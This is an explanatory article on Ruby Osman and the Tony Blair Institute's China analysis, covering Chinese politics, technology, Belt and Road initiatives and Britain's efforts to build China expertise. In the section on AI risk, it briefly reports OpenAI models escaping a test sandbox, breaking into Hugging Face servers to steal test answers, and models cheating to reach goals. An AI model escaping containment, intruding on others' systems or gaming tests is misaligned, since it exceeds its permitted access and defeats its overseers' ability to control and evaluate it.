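# Ruby Osman and China Analysis at the Tony Blair Institute

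## Career, roles and published record

Ruby Osman is a policy advisor who leads the work on China at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI), a London-based non-profit. Tony Blair, Britain's prime minister from 1997 to 2007, founded the institute and is its executive chairman. TBI advises governments and publishes policy papers under its own name, some aimed at British ministers and officials.

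Nearly everything on the public record about Osman's career comes from *Ruby Osman*, a one-paragraph profile on the website of the British Foreign Policy Group, a think tank that works on Britain's foreign relations. The profile is undated, and the wording used here, from August 2026, may be older. According to the profile, Osman helps "senior leaders" develop strategies on China at TBI. She focuses on how changes inside China affect its dealings with the rest of the world, including Britain. The unnamed leaders are presumably ministers, heads of government and the people around them, since TBI's clients are governments. Such advice usually stays private, so her short list of publications is a poor measure of how much work she has done.

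Alongside her TBI post, she sits on the advisory board of the British Foreign Policy Group, which is why it has a profile of her, and on the China committee of the Institute of Directors, a British membership body for company directors. The starting dates of both roles are unknown. The committee seat connects her with business, which is important in Britain's relations with China. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Reimagining the UK's China Capabilities* (2024), a paper on how Britain should build up its knowledge of China, companies often led the return to contact after Covid because ministers were hardly visiting. TBI also complains in the paper that Britain has too few China-focused jobs like Osman's outside government, and that mid-career China specialists have almost no direct way into the Foreign Office.

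Osman's only recorded role before TBI is as co-founder of the Oxford Silk Road Society. The British Foreign Policy Group calls the society a think tank and gives no date for the role beyond the word "previously". The society's name doesn't establish that Osman studied at Oxford or studied China, since people found societies in university towns for many reasons, and an Oxford student could have been studying any subject.

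No available source shows where or what Osman studied, any jobs she held before TBI, the year she joined the institute, or any titles she held there before her present one. A TBI staff page or a conference speaker biography would probably settle most of this, but neither has been found. The missing joining date matters most because it leaves unclear which of TBI's China papers appeared while she worked there.

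Biographies on advisory-board pages usually come from the person described, or are at least seen by that person before publication. The profile is therefore good evidence of a job title or a committee seat, which Osman would know and which the bodies concerned could easily contradict. It would be weaker evidence of the work's influence, which it does not discuss.

### Articles and broadcasts

Osman has written about China's foreign and domestic policy for TIME, Newsweek and the South China Morning Post. She has also appeared on the BBC, Reuters and the British talk-radio station LBC. The British Foreign Policy Group lists these outlets without titles or dates, and the heading for her latest research and analysis has nothing beneath it.

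The individual pieces have not been traced. There is no particular reason to doubt that they exist, since all six outlets keep archives and a false claim to have written for TIME would be easy to expose. But a list of outlets shows only that editors and producers thought Osman worth publishing or interviewing, not what she argued, when she argued it, or whether her views have changed. The dates matter a good deal on China, because an article from the months when Britain's Conservative government was arguing over whether to call China a threat would need to be read differently from one written after Labour took office in July 2024.

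If the texts turned up, the signed articles would also be better evidence of Osman's views than the broadcast appearances. A signed article sets out a position at length in words its author has approved, while a broadcast appearance may be a long interview or a twenty-second clip from one. Reuters is a news agency, so "appeared" could mean either a video interview or a quotation in a news report. For now, the dated list of Osman's signed work has no entries, and the closest thing to a statement of her thinking is the profile's one-sentence description of her subject.

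### TBI's own record on China

TBI has a longer and better-documented record on China than Osman does, and the two are easily confused. The institute was publishing on China by 25 June 2020 at the latest, when it released *Resetting the West's Relationship With China* together with opinion polling it had commissioned through YouGov. Blair wrote in the foreword that Western opinion had turned sharply more hostile to China during the Covid crisis, and that the West needed a strategic view of the relationship instead of a string of reactions. He also described China's rise as "both inevitable and right".

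Blair said much the same in China five years later. At the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in Tianjin in June 2025, he told the forum's president, Børge Brende, that it was important to see China "through China's eyes". He said that some people do not want a powerful China, but that they were a limited group and he profoundly disagreed with them. The account comes from Xinhua Silk Road (2025), a service of China's state news agency, which had strong reason to choose the friendliest lines of the conversation. But the remarks fit the 2020 foreword, so any selection probably did not distort his view much.

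Blair gave these opinions under his own name. He has held a public position on China for years, which is useful background to Osman's work at the institute he founded, but it is not evidence of her own position. Nothing connects her with the 2020 paper or the Tianjin conversation, and she may not yet have been at TBI in 2020.

### Who wrote the capabilities paper

*Reimagining the UK's China Capabilities* is the harder case, because it is the TBI publication that readers would most naturally credit to Osman. TBI published it on 15 November 2024, while the new Labour government was still conducting its China audit, a cross-departmental review of Britain's relationship with China. "Capabilities" means the people, skills, training and institutions that let a country understand China and deal with it. The paper has four chapters and 44 footnotes, and makes proposals for the civil service, Parliament,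 think tanks, business, schools and universities.

The paper has no byline or acknowledgements, and Osman's name does not appear in the text or notes. The Tony Blair Institute writes in its own name throughout, crediting a figure to "TBI analysis" and attributing its earlier reports to TBI. The paper does name several outsiders, including Sam Hogg of the commentary site Beijing to Britain; Rana Mitter, a former director of Oxford University's China Centre; and Olivia O'Sullivan and Bronwen Maddox, who are credited for a report from the foreign-affairs institute Chatham House.

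Wenxuecity, a Chinese-language website, reposted the Tony Blair Institute's *Reimagining the UK's China Capabilities* (2024) in translation, followed by English text. A link to the original and the line "By Multiple experts" appear above the repost. Whoever posted it does not seem to have had inside knowledge. The translation looks like unedited machine output, and its summary renders the paper's three goals of building capabilities within, around and before government all as "within government". The poster most likely copied the credit line from the top of TBI's own page, where it may have stood in for a list of names. If so, the paper had several authors, and TBI may at some point have shown who they were.

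It is quite plausible that Osman was one of them, since she leads the institute's China work and a paper of this size on China would normally involve whoever holds that job. The second chapter also covers how developments inside China could affect Britain and how China's engagement abroad is changing, which closely matches the description of her work in the British Foreign Policy Group profile.

The profile shows who held the job in August 2026, and the paper is 21 months older. In November 2024 Osman may have been leading the China work, working under somebody else, or not yet at TBI. The match in subject is also weak evidence, since anyone writing about China for a British policy institute would probably cover the same ground. The institutions mentioned in the paper don't help either. Several have an Oxford connection, including the Oxford China Policy Lab, but the paper doesn't mention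 the Oxford Silk Road Society, the British Foreign Policy Group or the Institute of Directors. Those omissions don't show whether the author had ties to the three bodies, since an author might leave them out for lack of any connection or on purpose despite having one.

Even a confirmed credit would not show that Osman agreed with every proposal in the paper. "Multiple experts" means a joint text, which at an institute is usually a compromise among its authors and the people who approve it. A co-author might have drafted the passages on schools and disagreed with those on security vetting. Unless a byline turns up, the paper can be attributed only to TBI, and nobody can fairly quote its proposals as Osman's.

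## How China's politics and technology shape its conduct abroad

According to the British Foreign Policy Group, Osman studies how changes inside China will affect its dealings with other countries. This approach assumes that China's foreign conduct starts with what its leaders need to stay in power and keep the economy growing. The idea is old, and *A Revanchist Chinese Foreign Policy with Xi Jinping’s Politics in Command* (2025) opens by describing Chinese foreign policy before Xi as an extension of domestic policy. NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, gives the example of China under Deng Xiaoping, who opened the economy from the late 1970s. China needed foreign capital and technology, so it put relations with rich countries first, even while its officials called it the world's largest developing country.

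Richard McGregor offers a rival explanation in *World According to Xi Jinping*. He argues that the Communist Party's aims abroad are longstanding and that Xi pursues them more aggressively because he has the economic, military and diplomatic means. On this view, a forecaster should watch China's growth rate and navy more closely than its party appointments. The explanations overlap, since McGregor also describes how Xi put national security at the centre of domestic and foreign policy.

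Osman's position between them is unknown because her articles and interviews have not been found. TBI has published on the same question, and the analysis below is the institute's.

### A forecast from the 2022 party congress

The Tony Blair Institute's most detailed account of Chinese domestic politics is *All Eyes on the Chinese Communist Party Congress* (2022), a guide published about two weeks before the party's 20th congress. The party holds a congress every five years to fill its top posts, including those on the Politburo, which then had 25 members, and on the Politburo's seven-member Standing Committee.

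TBI predicted that Xi would win a third term as general secretary and promote his allies. It believed wishful thinking was leading commentators to look for signs of a revolt over the weak economy and the zero-Covid policy of lockdowns and mass testing. Xi still controlled the propaganda system and had moved allies into the security posts, and at least 60 per cent of the Politburo were already known allies. New party rules no longer mentioned retirement ages and instead listed 15 largely subjective criteria, four of them about loyalty to the leadership.

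TBI argued that China's foreign policy would change little even if the congress went badly for Xi, because most senior leaders agreed on building a stronger national identity and on self-sufficiency against a West they saw as hostile. It also argued that the party would tolerate policies that harmed the country in the long run as long as they strengthened the party's authority.

TBI's main forecast was right. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Xi’s Gotta Have It* (2022) found that the congress confirmed the concentration of power in Xi's hands, the priority of security over open growth, and a more adversarial foreign policy. In *Xi's clean sweep*, McGregor described the new leadership as a loyalist line-up. But TBI deserves only modest credit, because many others predicted the same, and *Xi’s Gotta Have It* called the result "as expected, only more so".

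TBI was less accurate about who would become premier. It called Hu Chunhua the natural candidate by the usual standards, but did not predict a winner. It thought Xi was more likely to break the convention on age than the convention that a premier must have served as a vice-premier. Xi chose Li Qiang, who had never been a vice-premier, and Hu lost his Politburo seat.

TBI's more important forecasting error was about zero-Covid. It expected no imminent end to the policy and thought Xi would extend the parts most useful for social control. Street protests broke out in November 2022, and the government abandoned the policy the following month. DW's *China's youth unemployment* (2023) reports that China was holding hundreds of in-person job fairs by February 2023, after lockdowns had helped push youth unemployment to nearly 20 per cent. TBI had argued that Xi had closed most of the channels through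 which discontent could reach the leadership. That may have been true inside the party, but party promotions were a poor guide to what the public would tolerate.

The next congress is due in 2027. According to an analysis in China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese elite politics, assuming Xi gets a fourth term, policy is likely to stay stable on most issues except Taiwan, even as the question of a successor makes politics in Beijing more turbulent. If that happens, it will count against the view that upheaval at home quickly changes foreign policy.

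### Technology as a condition of security

By November 2024, when it published the capabilities paper, TBI had moved its attention from party appointments to technology. In the second chapter, it argues that China's top leaders now believe the country's long-term security and stability depend on innovation in critical technologies. The state is investing heavily in artificial intelligence, nuclear technology, semiconductors and the processing of critical minerals. Because China is so large, these decisions change prices and supply chains worldwide, and a British industrial strategy that ignores them will soon be out of date.

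As evidence of the leaders' outlook, TBI says that eight of China's 24 top leaders are "STEM technocrats", officials with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and that many more are rising through the ranks. The 24 are presumably the Politburo, which shrank from 25 members to 24 at the 2022 congress.

The number of leaders with engineering degrees is weak evidence that they have come to treat technology as a security matter, because an engineering degree is as compatible with openness as with self-reliance. Xi's two predecessors, Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, were both engineers, and they led China through the decades when it was most eager for foreign investment.

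The state's spending and regulation are more persuasive evidence. The Tony Blair Institute's *Moving Away from Fight or Flight* (2022), a commentary written after a discussion in Washington, describes how regulators cracked down on consumer internet companies while the state increased its financial and political support for critical and emerging technologies. The crackdown began when regulators stopped the $37 billion share sale of the payments company Ant Financial. The institute's congress guide put the damage to the consumer companies at up to $1 trillion in market value. A government interested only in growth would hardly have accepted that loss, but China's may have cared more about chips than about shopping apps.

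TBI's advice changed between the two publications. In 2022 it warned against policy based on fear and wanted governments to deepen ties between the Chinese and Western technology sectors through joint research, investment and staff exchanges. It worried that governments would force smaller countries to take sides, citing ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, which risked losing the right to sell to China. The Dutch government did tighten its export controls the next year. In 2024 TBI still wanted engagement, but complained that Britain lacked strategies to protect its advantages and guard its weak points. It quoted the American aim of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" over China and treated it as shared by both American parties. TBI had largely given up its earlier hope of holding the two technology sectors together, which was realistic.

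### The electric car example

TBI uses electric cars to show how China's industrial policy creates problems for Britain. China's electric car exports rose by 80 per cent from 2022 to 2023. TBI says this made China the world's largest car exporter, though most of the cars China exported in 2023 were not electric.

TBI argues that Britain needs a sovereign approach to Chinese electric cars, one that balances climate, growth, security and diplomacy according to Britain's own circumstances. The European Union has a large car industry to protect, and the United States wants to keep its lead in technology more broadly. Britain's interests are too different for it to copy either policy in full. China would prefer unrestricted trade, which would help British drivers buy cheaper electric cars but leave Britain dependent on a single supplier for a product it needs to reach net-zero emissions. Unrestricted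 trade would also annoy Washington and Brussels, which TBI expects to press Britain not to become a "dumping ground" for Chinese cars.

The reasoning is sound, but TBI does not address the harder question of whether Britain should impose a tariff, set a quota or restrict the software in Chinese cars. It also leaves out Britain's car industry, which sells many of its cars to the EU and would have much to lose from a quarrel with Brussels. A sovereign approach could easily end up close to the European one.

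It also requires bargaining power, since better relations evidently don't guarantee better terms. When Keir Starmer, then prime minister, visited Beijing in January 2026, Xi said that the "twists and turns" in relations had served neither country and called for more dialogue, DW (2026) reported. In *How the UK should engage with China*, Steve Tsang (2026) thought Starmer was right to go but called the resulting deals "paltry at best" and expected more new investment to flow from Britain to China than the other way.

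### From infrastructure to global rules

The Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of loans and construction abroad, made China known as a partner that paid for roads and ports with "no strings attached". TBI argues that Beijing now wants more say in setting the rules. Beijing promotes non-interference and each country's right to choose its own development path, under the slogan of a community with a shared future for mankind.

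| Initiative | Year | Purpose, in TBI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Belt and Road | 2013 | Up to $1 trillion of infrastructure, to improve connections and extend China's influence |
| Global Development | 2021 | Help countries meet the UN's development goals and move the development agenda towards Chinese priorities |
| Global Security | 2022 | Redefine security norms and challenge Western ideas of security |
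| Global Civilisation | 2023 | Promote "civilisational diversity" against Western ideological dominance |
| Global AI Governance | 2023 | Influence international AI standards and give developing countries more say |

In 2025 China added a Global Governance Initiative to the list, according to an article on LINE Today, a news aggregator. In June 2026 the government followed it with a white paper on global governance, in which it said China "will always be a member of the Global South", a loose name for developing countries. TBI was right about the direction of Chinese diplomacy, in which NIDS also sees a significant shift towards these countries and away from the great powers.

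TBI was less careful about the Belt and Road. It describes the programme as becoming "leaner, cleaner and greener", and its footnote for the phrase leads to the website of the People's Daily, the Communist Party's own newspaper. "Greener" is fair, since Phenomenal World (2026) describes a phase since 2022 built around exports of green technology and renewable energy, which connects the programme to the same industrial drive that produced the electric cars. "Leaner" is doubtful, because Phenomenal World puts cumulative spending at $1.4 trillion across 150 countries and says the programme is still growing. China has added a good deal of diplomacy to its building programme, but most of the money still goes into construction. The Global Development Initiative's special fund, which TBI cites as a sign of rising resources, is worth $5 billion, less than half of one per cent of cumulative Belt and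 Road spending.

TBI notes that observers credit the Global Security Initiative with China's mediation in the last stages of the 2023 Iran-Saudi agreement and with a July 2024 deal among 14 Palestinian factions. TBI calls this a low-risk model of mediation and expects limits to how far China will go beyond it. In *China falls short as a Global South “public goods” provider*, Oorja Tapan (2026) reads the 2026 white paper as a formal bid to lead the developing world and argues that China does not provide enough to justify that bid.

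TBI wants Britain to judge these projects case by case. Some digital infrastructure might lock a poor country into Chinese suppliers or create security risks, while elsewhere British development expertise and Chinese speed could work well together. How far the two countries can cooperate depends partly on why China pursues these projects. Tsang (2026), in *What the West fails to grasp about China’s strategy*, traces them to "Xi Thought", the leader's official ideology, and treats winning over the Global South and taking Taiwan as parts of one strategy. If Tsang is right, a joint clinic or solar farm would also slightly increase support for China in a future crisis over Taiwan, so Britain can't assess it only as a development project.

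### A shared interest in AI risk

TBI also says that Britain and China have an "underappreciated shared interest in stability", and its first example is managing the risks of frontier AI, the most capable models. It gives no argument for this. The claim had some basis in 2024, since China had signed the declaration at Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park the year before. Osman has made no traceable statement about AI, so the claim is evidence only of TBI's view.

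The Chinese model Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026 and could compete with the latest models from the leading American laboratories, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). Its makers promised to release it with open weights, which would let anyone with suitable hardware run it. That month Xi told an audience in Shanghai that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation". He promised that a new body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), would bring cooperation to Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America, and he called for AI systems to remain under human control.

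Xi's remark about human control fits TBI's claim, but the rest of the programme fits it less well. Chatham House regards WAICO as a counterweight to the United States, and finds that Beijing and Washington are arguing over who may have AI models while neglecting what the models do. James Kynge's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) connects China's wish to write the rules with the progress of its models. This is close to McGregor's argument that ambition abroad grows with the means to pursue it.

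The strongest evidence that China and the United States have a common interest came from an incident at OpenAI, an American company. During an internal test, OpenAI's models found an unknown software flaw, escaped their sealed environment and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test. A Chinese model could do the same, and neither government would want it to. In the same week, Britain's AI Security Institute published research in which every model it tested sometimes cheated to reach a goal.

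But a shared interest in avoiding accidents does not produce cooperation if each side fears losing more by slowing down. The main reason to doubt that the two sides will cooperate is TBI's own account of the technology drive. If China's leaders think their security depends on innovation, they will be reluctant to accept any limit that might leave them behind, and so will American leaders who want the largest possible lead. TBI describes both the shared interest and the technology drive in the same chapter but does not try to reconcile them.

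Cooperation could also do harm. *A Revanchist Chinese Foreign Policy with Xi Jinping’s Politics in Command* describes a Chinese strategy of using public-opinion warfare and legal pressure to wear down the resolve of weaker nations. The article is about East Asian security, not AI, but someone who accepts its account would expect Beijing to use a body like WAICO more for influence than for safety. Technical exchanges are also risky, because explaining how a model broke into a network teaches the other side something about how to do it.

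Chatham House wants Britain to keep Chinese open models available even if the United States restricts them, mainly because British start-ups cannot afford the largest American laboratories' fees. It cites an estimate that about 80 per cent of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. This position is in tension with its concern about what models can do, since nobody can recall open weights if a dangerous ability is discovered after release. However, open weights also allow Britain's AI Security Institute to test Chinese models without Beijing's permission.

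## How Britain should build its knowledge of China

In the third chapter of the capabilities paper, the Tony Blair Institute disputes the common complaint that the British government has too few China experts. It counts more than 50 China-focused posts in the Foreign Office alone and finds further expertise in the Cabinet Office, the business department and the security services. The problem, it argues, is that the knowledge stays within those institutions. MPs debate China using outdated or mistaken information, departments pursue conflicting aims, and policy has swung from David Cameron's "golden era" of close ties to Rishi Sunak calling China the largest threat to Britain.

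Lord Ricketts, a former national security adviser, is gloomier. He told PoliticsHome that the Foreign Office still has deep specialists, but that the rest of Whitehall probably has fewer China experts than it should. In Civil Service World's *'Whitehall lacks China expertise'*, he recalls that the Foreign Office had a strong team in the 1990s who spoke Chinese and had worked in China, because of the long negotiations over Hong Kong. If he is right, other departments need more China experts, and sharing existing knowledge more widely will not be enough. TBI's figure of 50 posts doesn't show whether he is right, because it doesn't measure how much the people in those posts know.

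TBI wants to build knowledge within government, in the organisations around it, and in the education people get before they might join it.

### Literacy before language

Much of Britain's spending on China capabilities has gone on Mandarin lessons, often part-time, which TBI thinks bring little benefit. It cites the US Foreign Service Institute, which trains American diplomats and estimates that professional working proficiency takes about 2,200 hours of study in Mandarin, 1,100 in Russian and 750 in French. An official studying three hours a week for 45 weeks a year would need about 16 years to reach that level in Mandarin, and would need further training to understand the language of party documents.

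TBI would rather expand courses taught in English on how Chinese systems work. Someone negotiating over critical minerals gains more from knowing who makes decisions in Beijing than from two years of evening language classes. The government had been trying out such courses since 2021. Its China training reached almost 1,000 civil servants in 2023, and the English-language courses reportedly had more applicants than places.

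If the civil service stops teaching beginners Mandarin, Britain could lose its linguists, because there may later be nobody to send on the advanced course. David Lammy, then foreign secretary, complained in June 2025 that "far too few mandarins speak Mandarin". Seth (2026), in *What is Beijing thinking?*, reports that funding cuts and dwindling student exchanges have already left the United States with a "major gap" in its language capabilities.

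TBI would keep intensive training for a few committed linguists. Some officials bound for China already get up to two years of full-time, one-to-one tuition. TBI would also use translation software and AI models to process Chinese text in bulk, though it accepts that this carries security risks in sensitive work. This is a good plan as long as the intensive courses keep their funding. They are easier to cut than short courses taught in English, which quickly produce impressive attendance figures, because a linguist takes years to train.

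### Security vetting

When TBI published the paper, about 150,000 people had moved from Hong Kong to Britain since 2021 under the British National (Overseas) visa scheme. Most speak fluent Cantonese and many have good Mandarin, but vetting often rules out applicants with close family in China by default. People who have lived in China for years also struggle to get clearance, so the government has the most trouble hiring those who know the country best. Many of the specialists it trains instead have spent little or no time there. TBI wants a review of the vetting rules that starts by treating the new arrivals as an asset.

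Espionage is a serious objection to looser rules. *Chinese spies are stalking Britain* (Birrell, 2026) describes how a court convicted two men of spying after a trial about the targeting of Hong Kong exiles. One of them, Peter Wai, had used his job as a Border Force officer at Heathrow to get into official databases, and received a ten-year sentence. Birrell also reports that police in Hong Kong questioned the parents and sisters of Simon Cheng, an activist living in Britain. A British official with relatives in Hong Kong could come under the same pressure, which is a good reason for vetting officers to ask about family.

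TBI suggests working with Britain's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance on better ways to manage the risk. That is a weak reply, because it doesn't settle what a vetting officer should do about an excellent applicant whose mother lives in Shanghai. But the Wai case also supports TBI's argument. According to Birrell, the police lacked the resources to translate evidence from some 200 seized devices, and seven more people they had arrested fled the country. Cantonese speakers with security clearance would presumably have helped, as would the bulk translation tools that TBI recommends. Judging applicants individually seems better than excluding whole groups, but it would add work to vetting, which can already take more than a year for the most sensitive posts.

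### Parliament and a British "China House"

The 2024 election brought in 335 new MPs. TBI wants the government to offer them and their staff briefings on China at several levels, tied where possible to their constituencies' factories, universities or Hong Kong residents. Most of what MPs hear about China comes from activist organisations and business groups, each with fairly narrow interests. British politicians' comments can also attract attention in China. When Lord Robertson, who was leading the government's defence review, called China a "deadly" threat in July 2024, Chinese media reported it widely and often presented it as official policy.

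TBI suggests that the Great Britain-China Centre, an arm's-length public body founded in 1974, could run the briefings. The government stopped the centre's funding in June 2022 and restored 70 per cent of it the following January, which made planning difficult. MPs might reasonably object to the government educating the people who are supposed to hold it to account. TBI replies that it wants better-informed debate, not unity, but the centre is not very independent of ministers because they can cancel its grant.

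TBI proposes a "capabilities champion" to coordinate the programme. This could be modelled on the US State Department's Office of China Coordination, known as China House, which opened in 2022 to align security, economic and diplomatic policy on China. Beijing to Britain and the Oxford China Policy Lab had already called for something similar. Failing that, TBI suggests giving more power to the China Cadre, a network across Whitehall that had more than 400 members at the time.

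The American example has since looked less attractive. In July 2025 the State Department fired its top experts on the South China Sea and closed an office whose priorities included Indo-Pacific security, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *State Dept. cuts China experts as administration says countering Beijing top priority* (2025). A similar coordinating office in Britain could stop departments from contradicting each other, but it couldn't protect specialists from ministers who wanted to cut their jobs.

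### Think-tanks, companies and the cost

TBI would spend some of the capabilities money outside government, where specialists can study a subject for decades instead of being moved on just as they begin to understand it, as civil servants are. It proposes paid secondments to think-tanks for civil servants who work on China, and an in-house think-tank to bring in outside experts, as the EU and India have done. It also suggests scholarships like the American Boren Awards, which pay up to $25,000 for language study in return for at least a year of government service. As a think-tank, TBI could itself benefit from this spending.

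TBI thinks companies need the government to explain its policy more than to teach them about China. Firms with large operations there often employ people who know the country at least as well as officials do, but the firms lack a clear idea of what the British government will allow. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers examine and block deals in 17 sensitive sectors. More than 40 per cent of the deals they called in during 2022/23 involved Chinese firms, but companies found it hard to predict which deals would be called in. TBI wants clearer red lines and regular consultation, especially with business people living in China, who rarely have the clearance to join internal discussions.

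TBI does not estimate the cost of these proposals. It says Britain should "spend smarter, not just spend more", and cites an estimate that Mandarin education returns at least £2 to the economy for every £1 spent. The Conservative government that promised in 2023 to double capabilities funding did not publish the old or new figure, so outsiders can't tell what the programme would displace. The Foreign Office's finances have also tightened. In July 2025 it planned to cut its headcount by 15 to 25 per cent by 2029, and was seeking 500 voluntary departures in 2025-26, according to Beyond the Vote (2025), a site that summarises parliamentary documents. Ministers would find it hard to pay for secondments to think-tanks while asking other staff to leave.

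### Schools and universities

Only 815 students chose university courses with a China element in 2022, down more than 25 per cent since 2014. TBI attributes the fall to better translation technology and the weak appeal of Chinese culture compared with that of Japan or South Korea. In 2022, 7 per cent of state schools and 22 per cent of independent schools taught Mandarin as a full subject to 11- to 14-year-olds. But entries for the Chinese GCSE, the exam taken at about 16, more than doubled between 2019 and 2023 to over 7,000, partly because families arrived from Hong Kong.

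The difficulty comes at A-level, the exam that decides university places. Until 2023 pupils could take an alternative, the Pre-U, which was open only to non-native speakers. England now has only the A-level, and native speakers win almost all the top grades. A pupil who learned Mandarin at school and hopes to get into a leading university, in any subject, is better off not taking the Mandarin A-level. Pupils who avoid it go two years without structured teaching, and schools have less reason to pay for the GCSE.

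TBI suggests adding non-language content to the A-level, approving a proposed A-level in Chinese Civilisation with no language component, or creating graded exams like those for musical instruments. The Chinese Civilisation A-level could draw pupils away from Mandarin, but TBI argues that Britain needs a small group of expert linguists and a much larger group of people who understand how China works, an idea it takes from Rana Mitter.

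Recruitment may matter more than a fair exam, because an 18-year-old choosing a degree has good reason to care whether it leads to a job. TBI says that outside the security services, the government had no posts in which new graduates could use and keep their knowledge of China. TBI therefore backed a proposed "China fast stream", a graduate entry scheme for future officials.

### Whether engagement understates the threat

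Some critics see the wish to engage as part of the problem. *Observing China*, published by the Council on Geostrategy, a London think-tank, shortly before the 2024 election, blames much of Britain's exposure on "a fundamental naivete" about the Communist Party's intentions. It cites Chinese state-backed investment in British nuclear power and the decision, later reversed, to let Huawei help build the 5G network. But it also calls for the government to learn far more about China and its political system, so it differs from TBI mainly on the purpose of that knowledge.

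TBI argues that Britain can engage with China without acquiescing to it. Several allies with tougher China policies than Britain's have met Chinese leaders more often, while British ministers made only three visits to China in the six years before Lammy's in October 2024. TBI also argues that high-level talks are the best way to press China to release the jailed Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai or lift sanctions on British parliamentarians.

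In *A Policy of Omertà on China Policy is No Longer Tenable*, a 2025 commentary for the defence think-tank RUSI, Charles Parton questions how much Britain gains by being careful. British exports to China rose during the diplomatic freeze of 2012-13 and reached a record in 2022, when no ministers were meeting. These totals suggest that TBI worries too much about the effect of harsh words in Parliament, though Beijing can still hurt a single industry, as it did with its tariffs on Australian wine. Parton agrees with TBI that expertise is in the wrong places. The Treasury, he writes, has the biggest say in China policy but no middle-ranking or senior officials with extensive experience of the country.

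### The outcome of the China audit

Lammy presented the results to the Commons on 24 June 2025 in *China audit* (2025). Most of the detail stayed secret. He said the review had found "a profound lack of knowledge" of China's culture, history and language, and announced a China fast stream, a global network of Foreign Office staff working on China, and an online advice hub for business. The government would also consult on the definitions of the 17 sensitive sectors.

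Lammy also announced £600 million for the intelligence services and said that China skills would be "a core focus" of a £290 million fund for reforming the Foreign Office. Neither sum is set aside for learning about China, and Lammy did not say how much of the £290 million would go on it.

The secrecy worked against one of the audit's purposes. TBI had hoped the review would give MPs and companies a clear account of what Britain wanted from China. RUSI's commentary points out that very few civil servants have clearance to read secret papers, and that some senior officials in departments that deal with China lack it. Officials without clearance could hardly follow the strategy. In the Chatham House comment *Is China friend or foe to the UK?*, Matthews (2025) called for a better plan and for public scrutiny of it. The Commons Foreign Affairs Committee made a similar complaint in letters summarised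 by Beyond the Vote (2026), noting that Australia and Canada had published substantial China strategies.

In March 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy warned that the lack of public detail, particularly on China, risked eroding trust. It also doubted whether ministers accepted that long-term security has short-term financial costs. The government replied in June that Lammy had kept the promise to update the House and that the audit was informing a "consistent, long-term and strategic approach". This reply did not address the lack of public detail. The audit was meant partly to spread knowledge of China, but it produced another document that few people could read.

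### What the government had adopted by late 2026

The fast stream matches TBI's proposals most clearly, though on a small scale. *Mandarin Language* (2025), a ministerial answer published by Parallel Parliament, says that from the 2026 intake it lets "a small number of new entrants" take a series of China-focused jobs with training that includes Mandarin. The pathway is part of the general diplomatic scheme, not a separate career. Civil Service Careers, the government's recruitment site, says that every entrant must pass the Developed Vetting check and have lived in Britain for at least five of the past ten years. A graduate who has spent six of those years in China therefore can't apply, which is the kind of exclusion TBI had criticised.

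The China Cadre has doubled to more than 800 people, according to UK Parliament's *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2026). In this parliamentary answer of 19 November, the minister, Chris Elmore, presented the growth as a response to the audit. Members need only have experience of working on China, so some of the increase may come from identifying people who already qualified.

Training has barely grown. According to UK Parliament's *China* (2026), the Foreign Office's programme with the Great Britain-China Centre taught over 1,000 people last year. It taught almost 1,000 in 2023. Beyond the Vote reports that just over 120 people were learning Mandarin in an earlier year with a similar total, so most trainees were already getting the general teaching that TBI favours. Part-time language lessons have also continued. *Not just for linguists*, an undated blog post by the consultancy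 College Green Group, describes 100 new part-time places and a pilot giving 150 learners just over 50 hours each. Fifty hours is about 2 per cent of what the American institute thinks necessary.

It is unclear whether ministers have decided anything on the vetting review, think-tank secondments, a British China House or the A-level. No source credits TBI's paper or Osman with the measures they did take. TBI described the fast stream as already "proposed", and the cadre, the English-language courses and the centre's training work all existed before the paper came out. Ministers may have read the paper, but they could have reached the same policies without it.

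Advanced Mandarin remains scarce in the Foreign Office. In the five years to September 2026, 58 staff gained Mandarin qualifications at C1 or C2, the top two levels of the European scale. Staff held almost 100 valid Russian qualifications at C1 or above in late 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *China* (2025). The figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts staff who qualified over five years and the second counts qualifications valid at one time. Ministers say such totals can't adequately measure the department's ability, but they have not offered a better measure. The reply was "many" when an MP asked how many officials specialise in China policy, according to UK Parliament's *China* (2026).

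Experienced people are also leaving. In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that several senior diplomats who had served in Beijing had left, which its sources blamed on spending cuts and a pay freeze. The Azerbaijani site Vesti.az relayed the story in Russian in *Лондон теряет специалистов по Китаю*. A senior official told the Financial Times that almost nobody at the top two levels of the civil service had lived and worked in China. The Foreign Office said its senior staff had considerable experience of China and that it would spend up to £5 million this financial year on China and language training. The money would pay for many courses, but a new recruit will need many years to replace a diplomat who knew Beijing well.

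Sam Hogg, whose site had called for a China House, was still making the wider argument in *Britain can't do China policy without China experts* (30 November 2026). By then he had left the Oxford China Policy Lab to research AI risk and biosecurity. TBI had warned in 2024 that Britain was losing China talent to other fields.
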